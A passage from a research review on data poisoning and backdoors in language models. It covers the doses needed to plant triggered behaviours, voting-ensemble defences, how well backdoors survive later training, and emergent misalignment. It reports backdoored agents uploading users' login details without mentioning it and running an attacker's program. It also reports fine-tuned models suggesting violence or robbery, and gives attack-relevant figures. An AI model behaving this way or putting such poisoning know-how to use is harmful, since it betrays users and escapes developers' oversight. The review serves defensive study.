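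Longer answers are harder to protect. When Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on people's preferences between chatbot replies, nine altered examples were enough to remove most of the guarantee. With a plain vote, the first token was provably safe for 46% of prompts with one model and 10% with another. The guarantees were better when the researchers required only that an attacker couldn't force a particular harmful reply. Developers usually care about preventing such replies, since it rarely matters whether an answer begins with "You" or "To".

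The vote also did well against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a target such as Tesla in their answers. In the worst case, this succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% of the time against the vote. No guarantee applied, because with that much poison every group would have received some. Each of the 20 models was trained on about the same share of poison as the single model but only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, so the number of poisoned examples may have mattered more than the share.

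These guarantees cover only fine-tuning. The 500 voters began as copies of one pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model would be present in all of them. To protect pretraining, the developer would have to split the pretraining data too. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and certifying an answer against that many poisoned documents takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. If 10 trillion tokens were divided among 501 models, each would get about 20 billion, which by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight suits a model with one billion weights. By the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that comes from limited data would be 5.7 times larger than for one model trained on all the tokens, so no developer would replace a leading model with these 501 small ones.

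If a learner were 500 times more sample-efficient, each of the 501 models could learn about as much from its share as one model now learns from the whole collection. Training them all would cost about as much as training one model of that size on everything, because each would process a five-hundredth of the text. Answering questions would still cost 500 times as much, so a developer might reserve the vote for decisions such as transferring money or deleting files.

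Developers today train a single model on all their data, so this guarantee doesn't apply. The proof depends on each document influencing only one voter. In a single model, every document adjusts the same weights, and a more efficient learner could learn more from bad documents as well as good ones.

### When the clean data contain no counterexample

The phone-book case also gives the best reason to doubt that sample efficiency protects against poisoning. Its tolerance, $N/m$, is the number of clean copies of the entry in question. Suppose that 50 documents in a million mention who founded a small company. Then about 50 false ones could outweigh them, and a better learner cannot raise that number, because nothing else in the collection bears on the answer. If no clean document mentions the founder, a single false document is the only evidence the model has.

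An invented trigger, such as a made-up coupon code, is an extreme case because no clean document contains it. A slow learner has some protection because it may not learn a pattern that appears only a few times. A fast learner loses this protection and gains no other unless it has learned from other cases that a coupon code should not affect which printer it recommends.

How small can the dose get? For some simple models it is one. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, studied linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. Suppose one feature, such as a pixel in the corner of an image, is zero in every clean example, and the attacker adds one example in which it has size $r$. Let $w$ be the model's weight on that feature. The part of the training objective that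 involves $w$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + C\max(0,\; 1 - rw)$$

The first term penalises large weights, and the second penalises getting the poisoned example wrong, with $C$ setting the balance between them. Increasing $w$ lowers the total as long as $rw$ is below 1 and $w$ is below $Cr$. The model therefore learns the poisoned example completely if $1/r$ is no greater than $Cr$, which means

$$r \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}$$

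The number of clean examples makes no difference, because the feature is zero in all of them. The poison also does not change the model's answers to clean inputs at all.

If clean examples do use the feature, the size that the single poisoned example needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean examples and to how strongly they overlap with it. Peinemann and colleagues extended the theory to simple neural networks, assuming very wide layers and weights that stay close to their random starting values. In experiments on standard datasets, including images and spam, one poisoned example achieved a 100% attack success rate at sizes well below what the theory requires.

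These proofs show that one poisoned example can be enough, but we can infer little from them about whether one web page could plant a backdoor in a chatbot. The researchers did not examine whether a defender would notice the poisoned example, and an image with one enormous pixel value should be easy to spot. Text also gives an attacker less freedom, because a document consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can't scale up a token the way they can a pixel value.

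### What feature learning changes

Large networks also learn which features to look for, and this can help an attacker. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a model that can only reweight fixed features with one that can learn a new feature from the data. In both, the attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\pi$ of one class and relabels those examples as the other class.

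In the model with fixed features, the poison tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. An input that contains the trigger is itself shifted by $\alpha$, so the total effect on its score is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. In the other model, the poison creates a detector that responds to the square of the trigger. The detector's own strength is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$ and its response to a triggered input is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so the effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. Keeping the effect constant as the poison gets rarer requires

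$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \quad \text{with fixed features}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \quad \text{with feature learning}$$

If the attacker's share of the data falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger with fixed features but only 10 times stronger with feature learning. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes in either case. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 15% of the time with fixed features and 97% of the time with feature learning.

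Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible mechanism for the finding that poisoning a large language model takes a near-constant number of documents. It only partly explains that finding, because with a trigger of fixed strength, their formula still requires a fixed *share* of poison, so ten times as much clean data would require ten times as many poisoned examples. To succeed with the same number, the attacker would have to make the trigger 1.8 times stronger, compared with 3.2 times for a model with fixed features. The experiments behind the fitted curves also used poison shares of 1% and above and drew their training data from bell-shaped distributions fitted to the images. The result still gives a reason to distrust safety margins calculated for simpler models, because a much fainter trigger may be enough to poison a network that learns its own features.

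The share still matters in their model because clean examples vary along the direction of the trigger, so adding clean data increases resistance to the poison. Something similar may explain an experiment by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) in *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*. They fine-tuned models on text with no trigger but a hidden slant in favour of a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, and they concluded that the effect depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the count. A reader of their post suggested that clean examples counteract a broad slant but not a made-up trigger, because clean examples never mention the trigger. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the results would also match if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough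 for the full effect.

The share of data that is corrupted is also the natural measure for damage to a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data of small language models without any particular target. Perplexity on clean text rose by roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share. Both $C$ and $a$ were higher for larger models. A higher $C$ means more damage, but a higher $a$ means less when the share is small, so these fits do not show whether larger models are more fragile.

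### What decides the direction

A simple odds calculation can put both arguments on one scale. It is an illustration and not a result from the literature, and real training follows it only loosely. Suppose that before training the odds against a planted lesson are $O$ to 1. Each poisoned document multiplies the odds in favour of the lesson by $L$, and each of $c$ clean counterexamples divides them by $M$. After $k$ poisoned documents the lesson is more likely than not if

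$$k > \frac{\ln O + c\,\ln M}{\ln L}$$

A more sample-efficient model learns more from each document, so both $L$ and $M$ are higher. If the odds start at a million to one against and there are no counterexamples, the dose is 250 documents when each poisoned document multiplies the odds by 1.057, and 20 when each one doubles them. The table assumes that clean and poisoned documents carry equal weight.

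| Odds against the lesson | Clean counterexamples | Dose at a factor of 1.057 | Dose at a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million to one | 0 | 250 | 20 |
| A million to one | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,020 |
| A trillion to one | 0 | 499 | 40 |
| A thousand to one | 0 | 125 | 10 |

Efficiency makes the biggest difference when the clean data don't cover the case. With no counterexamples, it takes less than a tenth as many documents to poison the faster learner. With 1,000 counterexamples, it takes only 18% fewer, because efficiency increases the effect of each clean document as much as that of each poisoned one. Adding a few dozen clean examples in which unfamiliar codes don't change the recommendation would therefore protect a fast learner more than a slow one, provided that the learner applies the lesson to codes it has never seen.

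The odds before training can favour either side. People learn quickly largely because they already have a good idea of which explanations are plausible, and a sample-efficient model would probably need something similar. A shopping assistant has read about thousands of codes that unlock special offers, so a code that brings up HP printers fits what it knows, while one that makes it lie about fire safety does not. The odds against the first might be a thousand to one and against the second a trillion to one, which in the table quadruples the dose. A model can therefore learn some planted behaviours very quickly and others slowly, so one test with a harmless trigger would not tell its developer much about the dangerous ones.

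The calculation also treats every document as independent evidence, which favors the attacker. If 250 reviews come from one printer maker, a careful reader would count them as a single opinion, but ordinary training updates the model on each one.

Splitting the data among separate models makes the developer less dependent on the learner's judgement. Suppose any single document can convince a learner of anything. The dose is then one document for a single model trained on all the data, but about 300 to change the majority answer of 1,000 models trained on separate groups of documents, if they split 800 to 200 on the question. Splitting works even against a trigger that no clean document mentions, because most of the models have never seen the trigger and behave normally. Whether sample efficiency protects against poisoning therefore depends partly on how the developer uses the data it frees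 up. Using all of it to make one model more capable gives the attacker a faster learner to poison, while holding some back for independent models gives the developer a way to check what the first one has learned.

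## How many poisoned examples it takes to plant a triggered behaviour

In theory, triggered behaviours should be among the easiest to plant, because clean data rarely contain the trigger and so do little to counteract the poison. In experiments, the amount of poison has ranged from about 20 examples to roughly half a million documents. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers planted and how they defined success, so a figure such as "250 documents" means little without a description of the experiment.

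### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They used three random seeds for every combination, which made 72 models in total.

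The planted behaviour was producing gibberish in response to a trigger. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the effect was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher for less probable text. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed.

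Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

The experiment tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so the number needed could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. That number might have halved from the smallest model to the largest without changing which attacks succeeded. However, the backdoor emerged at a similar stage of training in every model, after similar numbers of poisoned documents, so a large difference between model sizes is unlikely.

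Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. The attack's success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on the percentage.

The number of poisoned examples mattered less when many of them shared a batch. In one test, the attack worked after four batches made up entirely of poisoned text, or about 4,100 examples but only four weight updates. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each update includes. In a real attack, the number of poisoned examples and the number of updates that include them would be almost the same, because a few hundred documents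 scattered through a huge dataset rarely land in the same batch.

The results were similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the total number of training examples was 1,000, 100,000 or in between. According to the curve they fitted to these runs, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples.

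### Whether efficiency cancels dilution

The number of poisoned examples needed stays the same even when the clean data grow twentyfold. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models are more sample-efficient, which offsets the dilution. If they are right, a model that became more sample-efficient without training on more data would be easier to poison.

Their own results give some reason to doubt that there is much dilution to offset. When they changed the amount of clean data fourfold at a fixed model size, the attack worked about equally well. A hundredfold change in the amount of clean data used in fine-tuning also had little effect. A simpler explanation is that clean text without the trigger does almost nothing to undo the triggered behaviour, and that the larger models learned this particular behaviour no faster than the smaller ones. The gibberish results fit both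 explanations.

Other experiments vary the size of the model while keeping the data fixed. In the earliest, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models label hostile text as positive whenever it mentioned a chosen name. A model with three billion weights made this mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million, and learned to make it in fewer passes over the data. The trend reversed when they planted a cruder behaviour, useless output on any task. Scores fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and by 25 in the largest, which had 11 billion weights.

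In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught one of three behaviours: answering harmful requests, showing political bias, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, which was a backdoor. After five passes over the data, larger models had clearly learned more of the first two behaviours. They also learned more of the backdoor behaviour, but that trend could have been chance (p = 0.13).

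In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues estimated the probability that this reversal was real at 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for the backdoor. One possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. Another is that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to poison, which would make the others look robust by comparison. When Gemma 2 is left out, larger models' tendency to learn more from the poison is statistically clear for all three kinds of poison.

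Hu, Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that model size matters in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the agents did this at least once in 32 tries on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. On a single try, the rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%.

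Size is only a proxy for sample efficiency, though. A larger model also has more room to store rare associations, and Hu and colleagues suspect that it retains them better through later training. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may also lose their safety training more easily. They propose comparing how quickly models learn harmful and harmless behaviour, since greater sample efficiency should speed up both.

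Two experiments varied the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, while keeping model size fixed. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, lowering it tenfold reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 29.9%, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 8%. Both models were easier to poison at the higher learning rate. But a higher learning rate isn't the same as greater sample efficiency, because it can also make a model overreact to each example and perform worse overall.

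A proper test would vary model size and sample efficiency separately. Researchers could train small and large models on the same clean data with two methods, one of which learns more from each example. They would measure efficiency by counting how many examples each model needs to learn something harmless, such as a new abbreviation. Suppose a small model trained with the better method and a large one trained with the ordinary method both need 40 examples to learn the abbreviation. The researchers would then try to plant the same backdoor in both, using, for example, 50, 70, 100 and 140 poisoned examples, with several seeds for each count. If both models needed the same number of poisoned examples, and models of the same size needed different numbers under the two methods, efficiency would be the cause. If the large model still needed fewer, something else about size would matter too.

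### Behaviours that take more examples

Gibberish and German are easy to recognise and fairly simple to produce, but a useful attack usually requires something more precise. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to do what the user asked and, once the system date reached a chosen year, to also upload the user's login details. Agents trained on the full training set did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. With the least random settings, their replies never mentioned the upload. The training did not reward concealment, but its example replies came from clean conversations with no upload, so the agents learned to describe only the legitimate work.

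To find how many poisoned examples a backdoor requires, researchers fine-tuned a model with four billion weights 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it appeared on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, and success became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data did not predict success, and 750 poisoned examples could fail even when they made up 49% of the total.

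Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In four runs that differed only in their random seed, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the final training losses were within 0.007 of each other. A dose is therefore better defined as the number of poisoned examples at which an attack succeeds with a given probability. A developer who plants a test backdoor once and sees it fail learns very little about the dose, and watching the loss would not help.

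Clean examples still mattered because they taught the agents when not to upload the details. Of the 36 backdoored agents trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 uploaded the details on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones were that selective. An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples relative to clean ones therefore gets a backdoor that is much easier to notice.

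This took at least ten times as many examples as switching GPT-3.5 Turbo to German. The behaviour was more complex, since the agent had to reproduce an exact command, place it next to a legitimate one, and tell one year from others that appear in the clean data. But that may explain only part of the gap, because the two experiments also used different models, training settings and standards of success.

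Hu and colleagues needed far more poisoned documents still, since their 0.1% share was about half a million. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five combinations of model size and trigger that they tested. With 2,500 documents and a rare trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's program at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and on about one try in 1,400 overall. Even that rate could matter for an agent that works all day for many users, because it could meet the trigger thousands of times.

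These low-dose figures come from single training runs and vary a good deal. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the largest model's figure was 0.8%, lower than with 2,500. The 1.7-billion model reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller dataset, higher than its average of 4.0% with about half a million. These results are too variable to establish a precise dose, or to show that the number of poisoned documents alone determines success for behaviours this complex.

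The type of poisoned document also matters. With a different type, the same 0.1% share and trigger produced a success rate of 3.2% in 32 tries instead of 92.7%. A failed attack may therefore show only that the researchers chose a weak form of poison, so developers should base any safety margin on the most effective form they can find.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A backdoor planted during pretraining, months before release, has to survive all of the developer's later fine-tuning, which often has several stages. Souly and colleagues did not show that theirs would. When they continued pretraining on clean text alone, the German backdoor weakened slowly. In one run, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. They continued the clean training for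 at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

Clean fine-tuning was more effective at weakening the backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 harmless examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. Clean training beforehand also made the backdoor harder to plant. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start but not after 10,000 harmless examples, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

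Training against the planted behaviour itself worked fastest. Souly and colleagues poisoned two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one with 90 examples and one with 180, then fine-tuned both to answer German questions in English. With 100 of these corrective examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. For this behaviour, at least, weakening the backdoor took about as many examples as planting it. The corrections did not contain the trigger, so a developer could write similar ones without having found it, but would need some idea of what the backdoor does.

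In the earlier *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Claude to misbehave under a trigger, such as by writing insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. These backdoors were added in fine-tuning, so the experiment did not show whether backdoors from pretraining would also last. In Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the backdoor that made models output gibberish survived fine-tuning, but one that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

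After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' agents went through three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The ordinary trigger's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rates were much lower before any fine-tuning, because the model had not yet learned to work as an agent. A developer who tested for this backdoor straight after pretraining could easily have missed it.

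These results are compatible if later training mainly removes behaviours that it directly contradicts. The corrective examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo covered the situation in which the planted German appeared. The agents' clean training taught them to use commands and refuse harmful requests, but probably contained little about whether to download a program in the attacker's chosen situation. If that is the reason, adding more general fine-tuning data would not remove such a backdoor, but a few examples of the correct behaviour in that situation might. Model size may also matter, because some backdoors seem to be harder to remove from larger models.

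### When clean data make the poison work

So far, clean data have weakened a backdoor, confined it to its trigger or made no difference, but they can also make a backdoor work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists contained no German words but carried faint statistical traces of the instruction, which a second copy of the same model can pick up in training. Every request for these lists included the same user name, which served as the trigger.

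They fine-tuned a copy of the eight-billion-weight model on 5,000 of these lists. It never replied in German to ordinary questions, even those that contained the name. But when they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, made without the German instruction and for users with other names or none, the model replied in German to 72% of questions that contained the name and to none that contained other names.

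Adding clean data also lengthened training, so Clarke and colleagues trained another copy on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. That copy still never answered in German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German replies at most 4% of the time. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were poisoned.

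They explain this with a regression model in which either of two input features, the task of continuing a list of numbers or the name, could account for the German. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so nothing shows which one matters. Training tends to find the smallest change that fits the data. The task is a much larger feature than a single name, so the model ties German to number lists. When an ordinary question contains the name but no number list, the model replies in English.

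The clean data contain number lists without German. They rule out the task as the explanation, and the model then ties German to the name. The fraction of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger in an ordinary question is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ is the number of clean ones. The factor $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure, in numbers of examples, the model's resistance to changing what it associates with the task and with the name, respectively. This resistance is much lower for the task, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

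Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while unrelated ones leave it at 3%. The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples, since even unlimited clean data cannot raise $L$ above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$. The actual experiment required about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones.

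The formula cannot explain why a Gemma model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, or why the choice of training algorithm mattered so much. But the effect also occurs with data other than hidden traces in numbers. In one case, 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch in the corner caused a small image classifier to misread 9.8% of other digits with the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

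This makes it hard to give a single number of poisoned examples needed to plant a given backdoor. In the German experiment, 5,000 poisoned lists were harmless or highly effective depending on what else was in the dataset. Fine-tuning a model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore make the batch look safe when it isn't. Real datasets usually include plenty of ordinary examples for contrast, so an attacker may not need to add any. Developers should test suspicious examples mixed into the data they will actually train on, at several ratios.

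If a coupon code triggers the backdoor, clean shopping conversations in which an unfamiliar code changes nothing should weaken it, but clean conversations with no code can strengthen it. A developer who adds more ordinary shopping conversations might therefore be helping the attacker.

Under this formula, if a more sample-efficient model needed a tenth as many examples to change any association, both $a$ and $c$ would be ten times smaller. Then 500 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones would have the same effect as 5,000 with 100,000 in the less efficient model. The attacker would need a tenth as many poisoned examples, but the model would still need clean examples for contrast. Without them, $L$ would stay at or below about 3% however many poisoned examples the attacker added.

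### The doses side by side

The table gives the number of distinct poisoned examples and how many times the model saw each one. Fine-tuning often repeats its data, so the 100 examples in the first row amount to 1,000 exposures, four times as many as the 250 documents in the third row.

| Study | Model | Stage | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Tk-Instruct, 3 billion weights | Fine-tuning | Labelling hostile text as positive | 100, ten passes | 92.8% success |
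| Bowen and colleagues | 24 models, 1.5 to 72 billion | Fine-tuning | Insecure code in a certain year | 25 to 100, five passes | More in larger models, but not statistically clear |
| Souly and colleagues | Four sizes, 0.6 to 13 billion | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250, one pass | Success at every size; 100 failed |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning | Switching to German | 50 to 90, one pass | Over 80% success |
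| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Fine-tuning | Uploading login details | About 1,000, two passes | At least 90% success in many runs; none below 750 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 design, 4 billion | Pretraining, then clean fine-tuning | Running an attacker's program, ordinary trigger | About 500,000, one pass | 50.9% per try; 250 failed |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 design, 4 billion | Pretraining, then clean fine-tuning | Running an attacker's program, rare trigger | 2,500, one pass | 0.07% per try |
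| Clarke and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | Fine-tuning | Replying in German | 5,000, ten passes | 0% alone; 72% with 100,000 clean examples |

The low counts are mostly for simple behaviours that researchers tested before any further training, while the highest is for a precise action that had to survive three more stages of training. No row covers a leading model, and the largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion weights. These results support treating the number of poisoned examples as the main quantity for simple backdoors. This is less certain for complex backdoors, because Hu and colleagues have only single runs at low doses.

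### If the dose fell tenfold

As an extrapolation, if a new learner needed a tenth as many examples to learn anything, including poisoned behaviour, the gibberish backdoor would take 25 documents instead of 250. Those 25 documents would contain about 42,000 tokens, the length of a short book, or about one token in 240 million in a dataset of 10 trillion. The German backdoor in fine-tuning would take between five and nine examples, and the hidden upload about 100.

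One person can already write 250 documents, so in pretraining, a more sample-efficient learner would mainly change how reliably an attacker could get enough of them into the dataset. If one planted page in ten survives the developer's collection and filtering, the attacker must plant 2,500 pages today, but would have to plant only 250 if the learner needed a tenth as many examples. To keep the requirement at 2,500, the developer would have to let through only one page in a hundred. In fine-tuning, a contractor who writes a few dozen examples a day could write all the necessary poisoned examples in a morning.

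If fewer examples were enough to plant a triggered behaviour, models would also be more likely to learn one by accident. Twenty-five documents could come from a single website whose writers share an odd habit, such as always following a certain product code with a sales pitch. A sample-efficient model might learn that association as firmly as one planted deliberately.

Part of this fall in the number of poisoned documents needed might happen without a new kind of learner, because developers can already save data by repeating it. If repeated poisoned documents count almost as much as new ones, training for four passes would reduce the number of distinct documents needed to plant the gibberish behaviour from 250 to about 63. Developers who train for several passes should therefore measure the number needed under that schedule.

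The tenfold figure could easily be wrong in either direction. A learner that is more efficient because it judges evidence better might discount 25 near-identical documents from one source, so its dose would fall by less. One that is especially good at remembering rare examples might be poisoned by two or three. The most useful measurement is therefore the ratio of the dose to the number of clean examples the same model needs to learn a comparable harmless habit. If that ratio rises as models improve, they are getting better at distinguishing good training examples from bad ones.

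More sample-efficient learners should also need fewer corrective examples. If 100 examples are enough to weaken one planted behaviour today, 10 might do in future. This helps little with a behaviour the developer has already identified, because writing 100 examples was never the hard part. The larger benefit is that developers could train against more kinds of misbehaviour. With 10,000 corrective examples, a developer could cover 100 kinds at the current rate and 1,000 at the lower one, which improves the odds of weakening a backdoor that nobody has found.

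## How many examples it takes to change a model's values

Clean data should make a model's values harder to change than its response to a made-up coupon code. But a pretrained model may not have to learn new values from scratch. To predict its training text, it has to learn how many different characters behave, such as patient teachers, con men and science fiction villains. Fine-tuning then makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. A few bad examples might only have to switch the model to another character it already knows, and it would then take on the rest of that character's traits.

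The switch could take only a few examples. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the model is playing a careful adviser rather than a reckless one, and that a reckless adviser is five times as likely to give each piece of bad advice in the training data. Five examples multiply the odds of recklessness by 3,125, making it the more likely explanation. However, the same examples also fit a careful adviser who has orders to give bad advice on one subject, and no number of similar examples can rule that out. The outcome depends on how probable each explanation was under the model beforehand and on how training changes the model, so the idea needs testing.

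### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. Afterwards the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, or argued for getting rid of humanity. A copy trained on secure code did neither. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

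The best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the same researchers had fixed in advance.

Other kinds of bad data have a larger effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wrote 6,000 examples of wrong answers in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made GPT-4o more misaligned than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's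 answers from 0 to 40.7%.

Wang and colleagues also found that subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice. Subtle errors are also harder to notice, so someone screening the data by reading it is more likely to miss the more damaging kind.

### Whether fine-tuning selects a character

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a certain kind of text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most powerful one responded to speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary web text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

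In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million pretraining documents for text connected to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

Both teams found their features by studying models that were already misaligned, so the fine-tuning could have created those features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting the directions that represent such characters before any harmful training. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model made it misaligned. Both tests used random directions as the comparison. This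 is the best evidence that the fine-tuning draws on representations the model already has.

The models' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The stated purpose of the examples matters too. A teacher who writes insecure code on request is a different character from a programmer who slips it to a customer, and the misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues changed the requests to say that the code was for a security class.

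The smallest count comes from another experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon. The model began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The bird names contained nothing about telegraphs, so the model must have drawn on knowledge it already had. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. Clarke and colleagues trained two small ones on 600 such examples and got 19th-century answers at most 10% of the time until they mixed in modern bird names, which strengthened the effect, as in their German experiment.

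A rival explanation is that harmful fine-tuning just erodes the model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment, as this explanation would predict. But Wang and colleagues got just as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Fine-tuned models also don't simply return to how they were after pretraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions question by question and found an average correlation of only about 0.3. Some erosion probably occurs, but the idea that fine-tuning selects a character explains more of the evidence.

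### How few examples are enough

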